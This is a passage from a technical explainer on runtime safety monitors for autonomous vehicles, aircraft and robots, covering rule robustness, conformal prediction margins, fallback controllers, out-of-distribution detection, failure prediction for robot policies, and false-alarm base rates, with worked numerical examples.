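| 4 | 18 | 27 | 25 | −2 | Violated |
| 5 | 14 | 21 | 23 | 2 | Violated |

The robustness value is the smallest margin, −2 metres. The monitor can raise an alarm at step 4 because nothing later can undo the violation. If the gap at step 4 had been 29 metres, the robustness value would have been 2 metres and the verdict after step 5 would have been "satisfied".

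The result depends on how the rule is worded. A more lenient rule might allow a short gap if the car corrects it within one second. The monitor would then take the larger of each margin and the next one, which gives 12, 8, 3 and 2 for the first four steps. The smallest is 2 metres, so the same driving satisfies the lenient rule.

A robustness value reflects only the worst moment, so a gap that is 2 metres too short for one second gets the same value as one that is 2 metres too short for a minute. The value can also combine margins measured in different units. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a cart that must keep a pole within 12 degrees of vertical and stay within 2.4 units of the centre. The robustness value is the smaller of the two margins. With the cart at the centre,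 the pole's angle has no effect on the value until it exceeds 9.6 degrees. Engineers can avoid this by rescaling the margins before combining them.

### Checking the operational domain

A monitor can also check whether the system is still in the conditions its makers designed it for. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built such a monitor for a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It checks the aircraft's distance from the runway (which must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles), its roll (no more than 10 degrees to either side), its pitch, its yaw, and two angles that describe its approach path. The aircraft can get all six from satellite positioning and motion sensors, so the monitor does not depend on the network it protects.

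These checks are simple enough for engineers to verify, but they cover only what the sensors measure. The researchers' definition of the operational domain also required clear daylight and no fog or rain, but the monitor could not check these conditions because the data set had no weather records. When the researchers added artificial fog to test images and left the position data unchanged, the foggy images passed the domain check. Detecting them takes a different kind of monitor, one that examines the images themselves for unfamiliar features.

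The position check also showed that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64%, came from positions and angles inside the domain. The researchers removed the rest before training.

When a system leaves its operational domain, the evidence collected for that domain no longer supports its safety, though no one is necessarily in danger. A monitor that tracks how close the system is to the boundary can therefore be more useful than one that only reports crossings. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that restrict what a vehicle does as it approaches a limit, before its performance becomes unsafe.

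### Predicting a violation

Some violations can no longer be prevented by the time a monitor can measure them. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a drone that needs enough battery charge to finish its mission and fly home. A monitor that checks only the current charge may raise the alarm when the drone is already too far away to return. A predictive monitor forecasts the rest of the flight and calculates the robustness value of that forecast.

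The forecast may be wrong, so the monitor needs an error margin. Lindemann and colleagues calculate one with conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any predictor:

1. Engineers collect complete past runs of the system. They train the predictor on some and set the others aside for calibration.
2. They cut off each calibration run at a chosen moment, forecast the rest, and subtract the actual robustness value from the forecast one. A positive error means the forecast was too optimistic.
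3. They choose an acceptable probability of error δ and sort the k errors from smallest to largest. The margin C is the error at position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
4. During operation, the monitor subtracts C from each forecast and raises an alarm unless the result is above zero.

The guarantee is

P(forecast robustness − actual robustness ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ

With 99 calibration runs and δ = 5%, C is the 95th smallest error. Suppose this is 3 metres for the following-distance rule. A forecast robustness value of 5 metres then gives a lower bound of 2 metres. A forecast of 2 metres gives a lower bound of −1 metre, so the monitor raises an alarm even though the forecast itself satisfies the rule.

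The method works because a new run's error is equally likely to have any rank among all 100 errors, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. This requires the new run to resemble the calibration runs. More precisely, the errors must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability distribution (*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). The predictor doesn't have to be accurate, but a poor one makes C large and causes many false alarms.

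Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 fighter jet performing a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground. The rule was that the aircraft must stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. They trained a neural network on 1,520 flights to forecast the altitude, used another 5,680 flights for calibration, and set δ to 5%. In 96 of 100 test flights, the forecast was too optimistic by no more than C. All the flights that the monitor passed obeyed the rule.

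### How much the guarantee is worth

With δ = 5%, the error exceeds C in at most 5% of runs, so at most 5% of all runs can pass the monitor and then break the rule. But if the system breaks the rule in only one run in a thousand, a monitor that never raised an alarm would also meet that limit. A useful limit for rare failures requires a much smaller δ, and therefore many more calibration runs. A finite C requires at least 1/δ − 1 of them, which is 19 for δ = 5% but 999,999 for δ = one in a million.

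In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on driving data that Waymo has released to researchers. The monitors used small overhead images drawn from this data to judge whether the car had just kept a rule, and made no forecasts. The researchers used 50,000 scenarios for training, 1,066 for calibration and 567 for testing. They aimed for a lower bound on the robustness value that would be correct at least 90% of the time, and met this target for every rule.

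Results varied a lot between rules. The car always kept a rule about clearance ahead, and the better of the two monitors confirmed this in 97% of time steps. Another rule held in 62% of time steps, but the monitor could confirm it in only 33%. It gave an uncertain result in most of the remaining time steps.

A third rule held 96% of the time. The monitor wrongly confirmed it in about 32% of the time steps in which the car was breaking it. These errors are compatible with the 90% guarantee because they made up only about 1% of all time steps. Hoxha and colleagues also calibrated the monitors to a stricter standard, which requires the bound to be correct throughout a scenario. This eliminated the false confirmations, but the monitor could then confirm the rule in only 52% of time steps.

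The guarantee is also an average over conditions. Suppose the bound holds in 99% of dry runs but only 59% of rainy ones. If 10% of runs are rainy, it holds in 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95% of all runs, as guaranteed. If half the runs are rainy, it holds in only 79%.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) examined models that predict chronic kidney disease. Conformal prediction should have included the correct answer for at least 90% of patients, but it did so for only 22% to 25% of patients from a different database. The study suggests that such a drop could warn operators that a model is being used outside its valid range, but operators can measure the drop only once they know the patients' true condition.

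Adaptive conformal prediction tries to correct the margin during operation. After each step, the monitor adjusts its working value of δ:

δ(t+1) = δ(t) + γ(δ − e(t))

Here e(t) is 1 if the last bound was wrong and 0 if it was right, and γ controls how fast the working value adjusts. With Lin and colleagues' values, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each error lowers the working value by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and each correct bound raises it by 0.0005. Nine correct bounds offset one error, so in the long run about 10% of bounds are wrong, however conditions change.

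However, the error rate can take many steps to approach the target. With these values, the formula guarantees only that the error rate after T steps is within 181/T of the target. It takes about 18,000 steps to guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point, and the formula guarantees almost nothing over a 200-step trip.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated miniature race car driving around a corridor. When the car lost five of its 21 laser distance readings, a monitor using ordinary conformal prediction predicted 56% of violations. The adaptive version did no better on its own. When the researchers also retrained the predictor on cases it had forecast badly, the monitor predicted 94% of violations, but about a quarter of its alarms were false.

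A monitor can also invalidate its own calibration. If a car brakes earlier because of its monitor's alarms, its later trips will differ from the ones used for calibration. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that the guarantee may then no longer hold, and adjusts the margin to allow for the change.

### What happens after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if it leads to a safer action. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends the Simplex architecture for systems with learned components. In this design, a capable but unverified controller normally runs the system. When the monitor detects a problem, a switch hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. The simpler controller may drive slowly or only be able to stop, but people can still use the capable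 one most of the time without having to prove that it is always safe.

The simpler controller usually aims for what vehicle engineers call a minimal risk condition. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) defines this as a state of lower risk, and calls the action that leads to it a minimum risk manoeuvre. For a car, the manoeuvre could be pulling over and stopping on the shoulder. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that stopping immediately can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with someone.

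Another option is to ask a person for help. In the *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a monitoring system for automated vehicles, onboard monitors alert a control centre when the vehicle cannot resolve a problem itself. A human operator examines the camera images and laser scans and takes over control and responsibility for safety. The vehicle gets control back only after the operator confirms that the problem is over.

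### Whether the alarm comes in time

For a fallback to prevent harm, it must satisfy a timing condition:

detection time + reaction time < time left

The time left runs from the moment the problem becomes detectable until the last moment at which the fallback can still prevent the harm. For a car that has to stop, this is earlier than the moment of impact, because braking takes distance. If an obstacle becomes visible at distance d, and the car has speed v and can slow down at a rate a, then

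time left = (d − v²/2a) / v

Suppose a stationary obstacle becomes visible 60 metres ahead. The monitor takes 0.5 seconds to detect it, and the switch and brakes take another 0.5 seconds to respond. The car can decelerate at 6 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one.

| Road | Speed (m/s) | Braking distance (m) | Time left (s) | Time needed (s) | Stops in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 20 | 33.3 | 1.33 | 1.0 | Yes |
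| Wet | 20 | 50.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | No |
| Wet | 18 | 40.5 | 1.08 | 1.0 | Yes |

In the second case, the monitor works as well as in the first, but the car hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second (32 km/h). Slowing down by a tenth as soon as it rains would prevent the collision, and an operational-domain monitor could trigger the slowdown long before any obstacle appears.

A remote operator would be too slow here. If the operator needs ten seconds to understand the situation, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 200 metres in that time. The car therefore has to reach a safe state before it requests help.

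Predictive monitors give a system more time to respond by warning it before it breaks a rule. But in the F-16 tests, the error margins on the forecast altitude grew as the network predicted further ahead. Engineers who want earlier warnings generally have to accept more false alarms, and a false alarm that makes a car brake suddenly on a busy road can cause an accident.

### How a monitor can fail

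Many rules are hard to write precisely enough for a monitor to check. The British Highway Code tells drivers to move back to the left as soon as they can after overtaking, without cutting in. A monitor would need a number for how close counts as cutting in, which depends on speed and traffic. A monitor also can't check rules that nobody thought of. If Waymo's engineers had not considered a flooded lane on a fast road, no formula would have required the car to stop there.

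A monitor can be very useful where a clear rule exists, because it can check an action against the rule regardless of why the main software chose that action. For example, a separate monitor for the school-bus rule, with no exception for cars that seem to be blocking the bus, could have caught Waymo's error, provided it had correct information about the bus and its lights.

A correct monitor can still give a wrong verdict if the information it receives is wrong. Suppose the car's cameras overestimate every gap in the following-distance example by 5 metres. The margin at step 4 then appears to be 3 metres instead of −2, and the verdict is "satisfied". Similarly, a monitor can't detect that the car has broken a rule against entering construction zones if the car doesn't recognise the zone. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that their monitor knew the exact positions of the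 car and all obstacles. Hoxha and colleagues used conformal prediction to bound perception errors, but such a bound holds only while new images resemble the calibration images.

Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception components report their uncertainty along with their results, and return "unknown" when they cannot determine the answer. The monitor can then treat "unknown" as a reason for caution. A separate source of information, such as radar for measuring gaps, also helps the monitor. Such a source is harder to provide when the rule depends on what an object is, because complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks, according to Dario and colleagues.

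The monitor can also fail. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that supposedly redundant components may share software, communication links, calibration or power. Suppose the main controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one failure in a hundred. If their failures are independent, a dangerous failure gets past the monitor once in a million hours. If 10% of the controller's failures have a cause that also disables the monitor, this happens about once in 92,000 hours, roughly eleven times as often. Engineers therefore try to keep the monitor on separate hardware and test it by deliberately introducing faults.

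### What alarms add to the failure profile

A failure of the learned controller belongs in the failure profile even if the fallback prevented a crash. The alarm supplies much of the entry: the rule, the software version, the time, the conditions and the robustness value. The signals recorded just before the alarm may also help identify the triggering condition.

Alarms are usually far more common than crashes, so they provide evidence sooner. A fleet that drives two million miles a week and has one following-distance alarm per 10,000 miles will record about 200 of these alarms a week. If an update doubles that rate, the operator can notice within days, perhaps before anyone has been hurt. Robustness values can show a change even earlier. If the typical smallest margin falls from 6 metres to 3 after an update, the cars are driving closer to the limit, even if no monitor has raised an alarm.

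Operators need to interpret an alarm according to what the monitor checks. A rule violation counts towards the failure rate q_v(c) if the measurement was correct. Alarms from an operational-domain monitor mainly help estimate p(c), because they record how often the system meets conditions it was not designed for. If an alarm concerns an assumption in the safety case, the operator also has to reconsider that part of the argument.

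Predictive alarms are the hardest to count because the fallback changes what happens next. If a car brakes after an alarm and nothing goes wrong, nobody knows whether it would otherwise have broken the rule. Engineers can replay the situation in a simulator with the fallback switched off, but the result depends on how realistically the simulated road users behave. False alarms also belong in the profile, since a needless stop is a failure of the whole system even when the main controller did nothing wrong.

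The number of alarms also depends on the monitor. If engineers raise its threshold or it loses a sensor, the count may drop even though the controller fails as often as before. The operator therefore has to record the monitor's version and settings with each alarm, and check other records, such as crash reports, traffic citations and complaints, for failures that caused no alarm.

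## Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs and predict failure

Rule monitors miss problems that no rule covers or that they have no data on, such as the fog in the aircraft images. Engineers therefore add monitors that learn from examples. Some compare each input with the network's training data, and others estimate whether the system is about to fail at its task.

### Scoring unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution input is one that differs substantially from a network's training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car that has to recognise traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the operational domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training images may contain too few examples of it. The network can also fail to learn a sign that the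 images do cover.

Familiar objects can look unfamiliar too. A network trained on daytime images may be used on the same roads at night, a camera may start producing blurred images, or the rain may be heavier than the designers expected. Statisticians call this covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for any given input stays the same.

A detector gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it is and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. One widely used score, the energy score, is among six monitoring methods that Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, compared. It uses the logits, the numbers that a classifier calculates for each class just before it gives an answer:

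energy(x) = −ln(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^z_K)

Here z₁ to z_K are the logits for the K classes. Networks tend to produce larger logits for inputs that resemble their training data, so a higher energy suggests a less familiar input.

Suppose a network that recognises cars, bicycles and pedestrians produces the logits 8, 1 and 0 for a clear photograph of a car. The energy is −8.0. For an overturned trailer, it produces 3, −4 and −5, and the energy is −3.0. A monitor that raises an alarm when the energy is above −5 would flag the trailer. The network's confidence would not have revealed the problem, because it depends only on the differences between the logits, which are the same in both cases. The network is 99.9% confident each time that the image shows a car.

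Other scores use a network's internal features, the intermediate numbers that its layers calculate. A box monitor records the range of each feature during training and raises an alarm when a new input's features fall outside these ranges. A distance-based monitor measures how far the new input's features are from those of the nearest training examples.

### Thresholds and measures of accuracy

Engineers set the threshold with separate calibration data. If they accept false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs, they can score 1,000 such inputs and put the threshold at the 950th smallest score. They can do this without any unfamiliar inputs, but they need some to measure how many the detector catches.

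The detection rate is the share of cases needing an alarm in which the detector raises one. The false alarm rate is the share of all other cases in which it raises one. Lowering the threshold increases both rates. Researchers often plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

The area under this curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen case that needs an alarm scores higher than a randomly chosen case that doesn't. Suppose three failed runs score 9, 6 and 3, and three successful runs score 5, 2 and 1. The failed run scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the area is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

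The area is useful for comparing scores before anyone has chosen a threshold, but it includes thresholds that no operator would use. Two detectors with the same area can differ greatly in how many failures they catch at a 1% false alarm rate. Balanced accuracy describes performance at one threshold. It averages the detection rate and the share of failure-free cases that raise no alarm, so guessing gives 50%.

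### Why unfamiliar does not mean failing

Guérin and colleagues argue that engineers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects the network's wrong answers. Recognising unfamiliar inputs is a different task, and a monitor's success at it can mislead engineers about how well it rejects wrong answers.

Brightening a standard set of small photographs in steps reduced a network's accuracy from about 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. It is unclear at which step the photographs become out-of-distribution. A detector that rejected every photograph at the 80% step would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. The network also got about 6% of the original photographs wrong, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs is not designed to reject those because they are familiar.

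The researchers then tested two network designs on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, for a total of 54 test cases. Some sets showed new kinds of object, some contained blurred or otherwise altered images, and some contained images altered to deceive the network. Since the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect detector of them. In most cases with new kinds of object, even this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed a larger share with the other two types of image.

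A detector of unfamiliar inputs would usually miss a larger share of a network's errors in service than in a test, because unfamiliar inputs may be much rarer in service. Suppose a network gets 6% of familiar inputs and all unfamiliar inputs wrong. If half of all inputs are unfamiliar, a perfect detector catches 94% of the errors. If only 1% are unfamiliar, it catches 14%, because most errors are then on familiar inputs.

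The choice of test also affected which of the six monitors looked best, so a developer who picks the best detector of unfamiliar inputs may not get the best detector of errors. Guérin and colleagues found a small improvement that takes almost no extra work. Fitting a box monitor without the few training images that the network got wrong raised the average share of errors the monitor caught from 75% to 77%.

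Later researchers have largely accepted the argument. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is familiar. Dario and colleagues agree that monitors using a network's features or outputs should be judged this way, but they still see a use for detectors that examine only the input, as a separate precaution before the network runs.

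### A test on images from landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues tried both kinds of monitor on their runway detector, using 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The detector made an error on 20.2% of the images. Besides the position check, the researchers used an image check and a box monitor on the network's internal features. The image check compares simple properties, such as brightness and colour saturation, with those of the training images.

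They reported their results as shares of all images. Converting these into detection and false alarm rates gives the following:

| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position check | 23% | 20% |
| Image check | 20% | 19% |
| Box monitor | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

The position and image checks rejected correct results almost as often as wrong ones, so their alarms were little evidence that the network had made an error. The three monitors together caught about half of the errors, mainly because they rejected so many images. The network was still wrong on 18% of the images they accepted, compared with 20% without a monitor. The box monitor alone did about as well and rejected far fewer images.

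The position check was not designed to find errors, and the researchers judged the network strictly, requiring a 70% overlap between the predicted and true runway outlines. Even so, they conclude that monitors like these make a system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

The image check was much more useful on images the researchers had deliberately corrupted. In the densest artificial fog, it caught 96% of the errors, while the box monitor caught 27%. With the strongest artificial noise, the network got 82% of the images wrong. The image check caught all of these errors, and the box monitor caught only 6%. Dario and colleagues explain that a monitor that depends on the network is more sensitive to anything that disturbs the network.

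But the image check also rejected 94% of the correct results in the densest fog, where the network was still right on 71% of the images. The researchers consider this acceptable because such images are rare. That is reasonable for a faulty camera, but less so at an airport where fog is common. The researchers recommend first using the image check to remove clearly abnormal images, then using the box monitor to look for errors in the rest.

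### Predicting that a robot will fail its task

A robot can misread one image and still finish its task, so some researchers train monitors to predict whether the whole task will fail. *SAFE* (2025) presents such a monitor for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. At each step, a small second network calculates a failure score from the model's internal features. It learns from complete runs that people have labelled only as successes or failures.

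The researchers tested it on a real robot arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or placing a marker in a cup. They collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each task, 780 in total, and kept three tasks out of training. The area under the ROC curve was 0.87 on new runs of the training tasks, but only 0.64 on the three tasks kept out of training. The best competing method, based on distances between features, scored 0.80 and 0.60.

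In simulation, the drop was much smaller, from about 0.82 to 0.78. The researchers suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. Such drops matter because people can give the robot any instruction, so it will often face tasks the monitor wasn't trained on.

To measure warning time, people watched videos of the failed runs and marked when they would have intervened, and the monitor often raised its alarm before that point. In one set of simulated tasks, it flagged 40% of the failures right after the first step. Alarms that early probably reflect how difficult the task or the starting position is, since the robot couldn't yet have dropped an object or missed a grasp. They could help an operator decide whether to let the robot begin.

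Failed runs are expensive to collect, and past failures never cover every future one. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, developed a method called FAIL-Detect that needs only successful runs. Its best score came from a network that learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise with a normal distribution. For a new observation o, the score is

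score(o) = |Z(o)|²

where Z(o) is the list of noise values that the network produces and |Z(o)|² is the sum of their squares. An observation unlike those in successful runs tends to produce unusually large values. The threshold changes during the run. At each time step, it is the average score of successful calibration runs plus a margin from conformal prediction.

Xu and colleagues tested several scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, in which a two-armed robot folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. They used 2,000 runs in simulation but only 50 on the real robot. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the robot. A monitor with 74% balanced accuracy could, for example, catch 74% of failures and raise false alarms on 26% of successful runs. These averages are somewhat optimistic because they use the best score in each setting,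 and an operator has to choose one score in advance.

Alarms usually came before a successful run would have ended, and they often coincided with a visible mistake, such as an object slipping out of the gripper. The robot can then stop or try again, but the alarm comes too late to prevent the slip.

### Alarms that only measure time

Researchers usually score a monitor's results per run. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), for example, a failure counts as detected if the monitor raises an alarm at any step of the failed run. Many tests also end a run as soon as the robot succeeds but let a failing robot continue until a time limit. A monitor can then appear accurate by raising an alarm whenever a run takes unusually long.

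*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared published monitors with a simple clock that does this. In one task, PushT, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. FIPER, a failure predictor from 2025, detected 98% of the failures on this task but raised false alarms on 56% of the successful runs, for a balanced accuracy of 71%. The clock detected every failure and raised false alarms on only 6% of successful runs, for a balanced accuracy of 97%. It matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks.

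The researchers confirmed the cause with 816 new simulated runs. The clock's balanced accuracy was 50% when every run lasted equally long, and rose to 96.5% when they ended the same runs at the moment of success.

A clock is a legitimate monitor because a run that takes too long has probably gone wrong, but it raises its alarm only after most successful runs would have finished, which is often too late to help. When Li and colleagues used a measure that gives less credit for late alarms, the clock never did significantly better than FIPER. They also compared only runs that were still going at a given moment. A quarter of the way to the time limit, FIPER's balanced accuracy in this comparison was 53% on PushT and between 55% and 67% on three other tasks.

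The real-robot tests in *SAFE* avoided this problem by giving all runs of a task the same length. In simulation, the researchers cut every run to the length of the shortest run of that task. But mixing results from several tasks can also inflate a monitor's score. Li and colleagues found that, in the simulated data released with *SAFE*, predicting failure from only the task and its failure rate in other runs gave an area of 0.84. A monitor can therefore score well on familiar tasks by recognising the hard ones, without using any information about how the current run is going.

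A stricter test counts only alarms that come before the failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this test. The researchers also trained their monitor on the part of each failed run before the mistake became apparent. They reasoned that from later images the monitor would learn what a failed run looks like, which is less useful for predicting failure. Their data set contains 3,180 runs, and an AI model marked the time and type of each failure from video.

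The monitor's score is the area under the curve of early detections for false alarm rates up to 40%, scaled so that 100 is perfect and random alarms would score about 20. On unfamiliar simulated tasks, the monitor scored between 39 and 48. On eight real tasks, with one left out of training each time, it scored 48 on the familiar tasks and 26 on the unfamiliar one, so it gives little more early warning than chance on unfamiliar real tasks.

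A monitor can also warn earlier by examining the robot's planned actions. *ReAP* (2026) uses one model to assess the current image and another to estimate the risk of the next few actions before the robot carries them out.

### When failures are rare

Half of the real-robot runs in *SAFE* were failures. A system that is good enough to put into service fails much less often, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose 1 episode in 10,000 fails, and a monitor has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. In a million episodes:

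- 100 episodes fail, and the monitor detects 95 of them.
- 999,900 episodes succeed, and the monitor raises a false alarm on 9,999 of them.

That is about 105 false alarms for every true one. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate the share of alarms that are real:

share of real alarms = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of episodes that fail, D is the detection rate and F is the false alarm rate. In this example the result is 0.94%, so an operator who sees an alarm should still expect the episode to succeed. But the alarm is very informative, because it raises the estimated probability of failure from 0.01% to 0.94%.

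| Episodes that fail | False alarm rate | True alarms per million episodes | False alarms per million episodes | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 1.04 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 105 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 1.05 |

The detection rate is 95% in every row. For true alarms to be about as common as false ones, the false alarm rate has to be about as low as the failure rate.

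Current robot monitors have false alarm rates that are far too high for systems that rarely fail. Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated theirs for false alarm rates between 10% and 50%. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a monitor at the 10% setting would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every true one, even if it detected every failure. Podolinsky and colleagues calculated that at least 58% to 71% of their monitor's alarms would be real, but failures were common in their tests.

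Small calibration sets also limit how low a false alarm rate a monitor can guarantee. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) set its alarm threshold with 20 runs per task, which can guarantee a rate of about 5% at best. Guaranteeing 0.01% would take 9,999 successful runs.

A false alarm rate also needs a unit, such as per check or per trip. A monitor that makes ten checks a second makes 6,000 during a ten-minute trip. To raise a false alarm on only 1% of trips, it must average fewer than two false alarms per million checks, assuming the checks are independent.

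### Reducing false alarms and their cost

An operator can combine two monitors and act only when both raise an alarm. If each detects 95% of failures and has a 1% false alarm rate, and their errors are independent, the pair detects 90% of failures with a 0.01% false alarm rate. In the example above, this reduces false alarms from 105 to about 1.1 for each true alarm.

However, the two monitors' errors may share a cause, such as a strange shadow, just as the errors of a controller and its monitor may. If the second monitor also raises an alarm in 10% of the first one's false alarms, the combined false alarm rate is 0.1%, and there are about 11 false alarms per true one. Monitors that use different information, such as camera images and the force on a gripper, are less likely to share errors.

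If the monitors' errors are independent, acting when either one raises an alarm increases detection to 99.75% but almost doubles false alarms. Dario and colleagues combined their three monitors in this way, which is why the combination rejected so many correct results.

The second monitor can be slower and more expensive if it runs only after the first raises an alarm. A large vision-language model or a person could examine the 1% of episodes that the first monitor flags. This works only if the robot can wait safely for the answer.

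Another remedy is to require several alarms in a row. If random noise causes a false alarm in 1% of checks, three independent checks will all be wrong only once in a million times. But many false alarms have a lasting cause, such as an unusual floor colour, so repeating the check won't remove them. Waiting also uses up warning time. Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor calculates a score every 0.4 seconds in simulation, so waiting for three alarms would delay the response by 0.8 seconds.

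The operator can also choose a response mild enough to use often. With 105 false alarms per true one, the system responds about 106 times for each failure it detects. If the response is to drive more slowly for a stretch, which adds five seconds to the trip, the total delay is about nine minutes per detected failure, which is worth accepting to avoid a serious crash. Emergency braking 106 times could easily cause more harm than it prevents.

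Engineers can therefore set a low threshold at which the system slows down, keeps a larger distance or collects more data, and a high threshold at which it stops. Podolinsky and colleagues also suggest choosing the response by the type of failure. Their monitor ranks ten failure modes, and an operator could respond to the most dangerous of the top three by stopping, retrying or handing over to a person.

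They also demonstrated automatic corrections. When the score crossed the threshold, the system paused the robot, moved its gripper towards the target and let the robot continue. In one example, the robot then picked up a toy mushroom that it would otherwise have missed. They did not measure how often these corrections work.

### How monitors lose their calibration

An alarm threshold, like a predictive monitor's error margin, is reliable only in conditions that resemble the calibration data. Yet researchers commonly calibrate on one set of tasks and test on another. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges that the guaranteed false alarm rate holds only approximately in that case.

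Xu and colleagues tested their towel-folding robot with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar spatula nearby, and their cleaning robot with a green towel instead of a white or grey one. With alarm thresholds set under the usual conditions, most methods performed worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. The researchers point out that many of those successful runs were slow or jerky, so the alarms had some justification. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but an operator can collect such runs only after conditions have changed.

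Podolinsky and colleagues used a calibration method that limits both false alarms and missed early detections, and returns no threshold if it can't meet both limits. At most settings, it returned none in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments. When it returned one, both limits held for new runs of familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of the experiments with a threshold, compared with at most 21% for older methods. Some of this advantage may come from leaving out the hardest cases, since the older methods always returned a threshold. Still, operators benefit from knowing before deployment that a monitor can't meet both limits.

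*SAFECAST* (2026) tries to make the monitor from *SAFE* more robust by changing the data used to train and calibrate it, without modifying the robot's own model.

Software updates are a particular problem for monitors that read a network's internal features, because retraining the network changes those features and the same value may then mean something different. For this reason, *SAFE* had to train separate monitors for two versions of one robot model. Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor takes only seven seconds to retrain, but engineers first need labelled runs from the updated robot. The team's labelling costs about one cent per failed run, so collecting the runs is likely to be the expensive part.

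### Noticing the loss without known outcomes

If operators learn how each episode ended, they can check the false alarm rate. Suppose engineers set a monitor to a 1% false alarm rate, and 2,000 episodes have since succeeded. About 20 of these should have raised an alarm, so 40 would be strong evidence that the rate has risen above 1%. The detection rate takes much longer to check because failures are rare. If 1 episode in 10,000 fails, operators need about 200,000 episodes to see 20 failures.

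The operator may also learn of an outcome weeks later, for example when a customer reports a damaged item. The operator can still use it if the system stored a score for every episode, including those that raised no alarm.

Operators of many systems never learn the true outcomes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, explains that operators often watch for changes in the system's inputs and predictions instead. For a camera, they could track average brightness or the share of images that a detector flags as unfamiliar. After a change, the calibration may no longer apply, but errors haven't necessarily increased, because a network may handle the new inputs well.

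The operator can also track the alarm rate without knowing which episodes failed. This rate is πD + (1 − π)F, or about 1.01% in the base-rate example, where nearly all of the alarms are false. If the alarm rate rises to 3%, either the false alarm rate has roughly tripled or at least 2% of episodes are now failing, 200 times as many as before. The operator needs to investigate in either case, and looking at a few dozen of the new alarms should usually be enough to show which has happened.

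However, the alarm rate gives almost no information about missed failures. If the monitor stopped detecting failures, the alarm rate would fall only from 1.009% to 1.000%. Reviewing random episodes that raised no alarm wouldn't help much either, because only about 1 in 200,000 of them is a missed failure when the monitor works as intended.

Engineers can instead test the monitor on known failures. After each update, they can replay recordings of past failures through the new software and count how many still raise an alarm. They can also stage failures, for example by giving a warehouse robot an item they know it will drop. These tests cover only known failure modes. To look for others, reviewers can sample more heavily from episodes that scored just below the alarm threshold, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling, as in importance sampling.

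Recorded outcomes can also be wrong. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examines simulated runs in which the robot's own check reported success although the task had failed. Joint data could distinguish some of these runs from real successes, but only through speed differences of about one part in a thousand, which a real robot's sensors would not detect.

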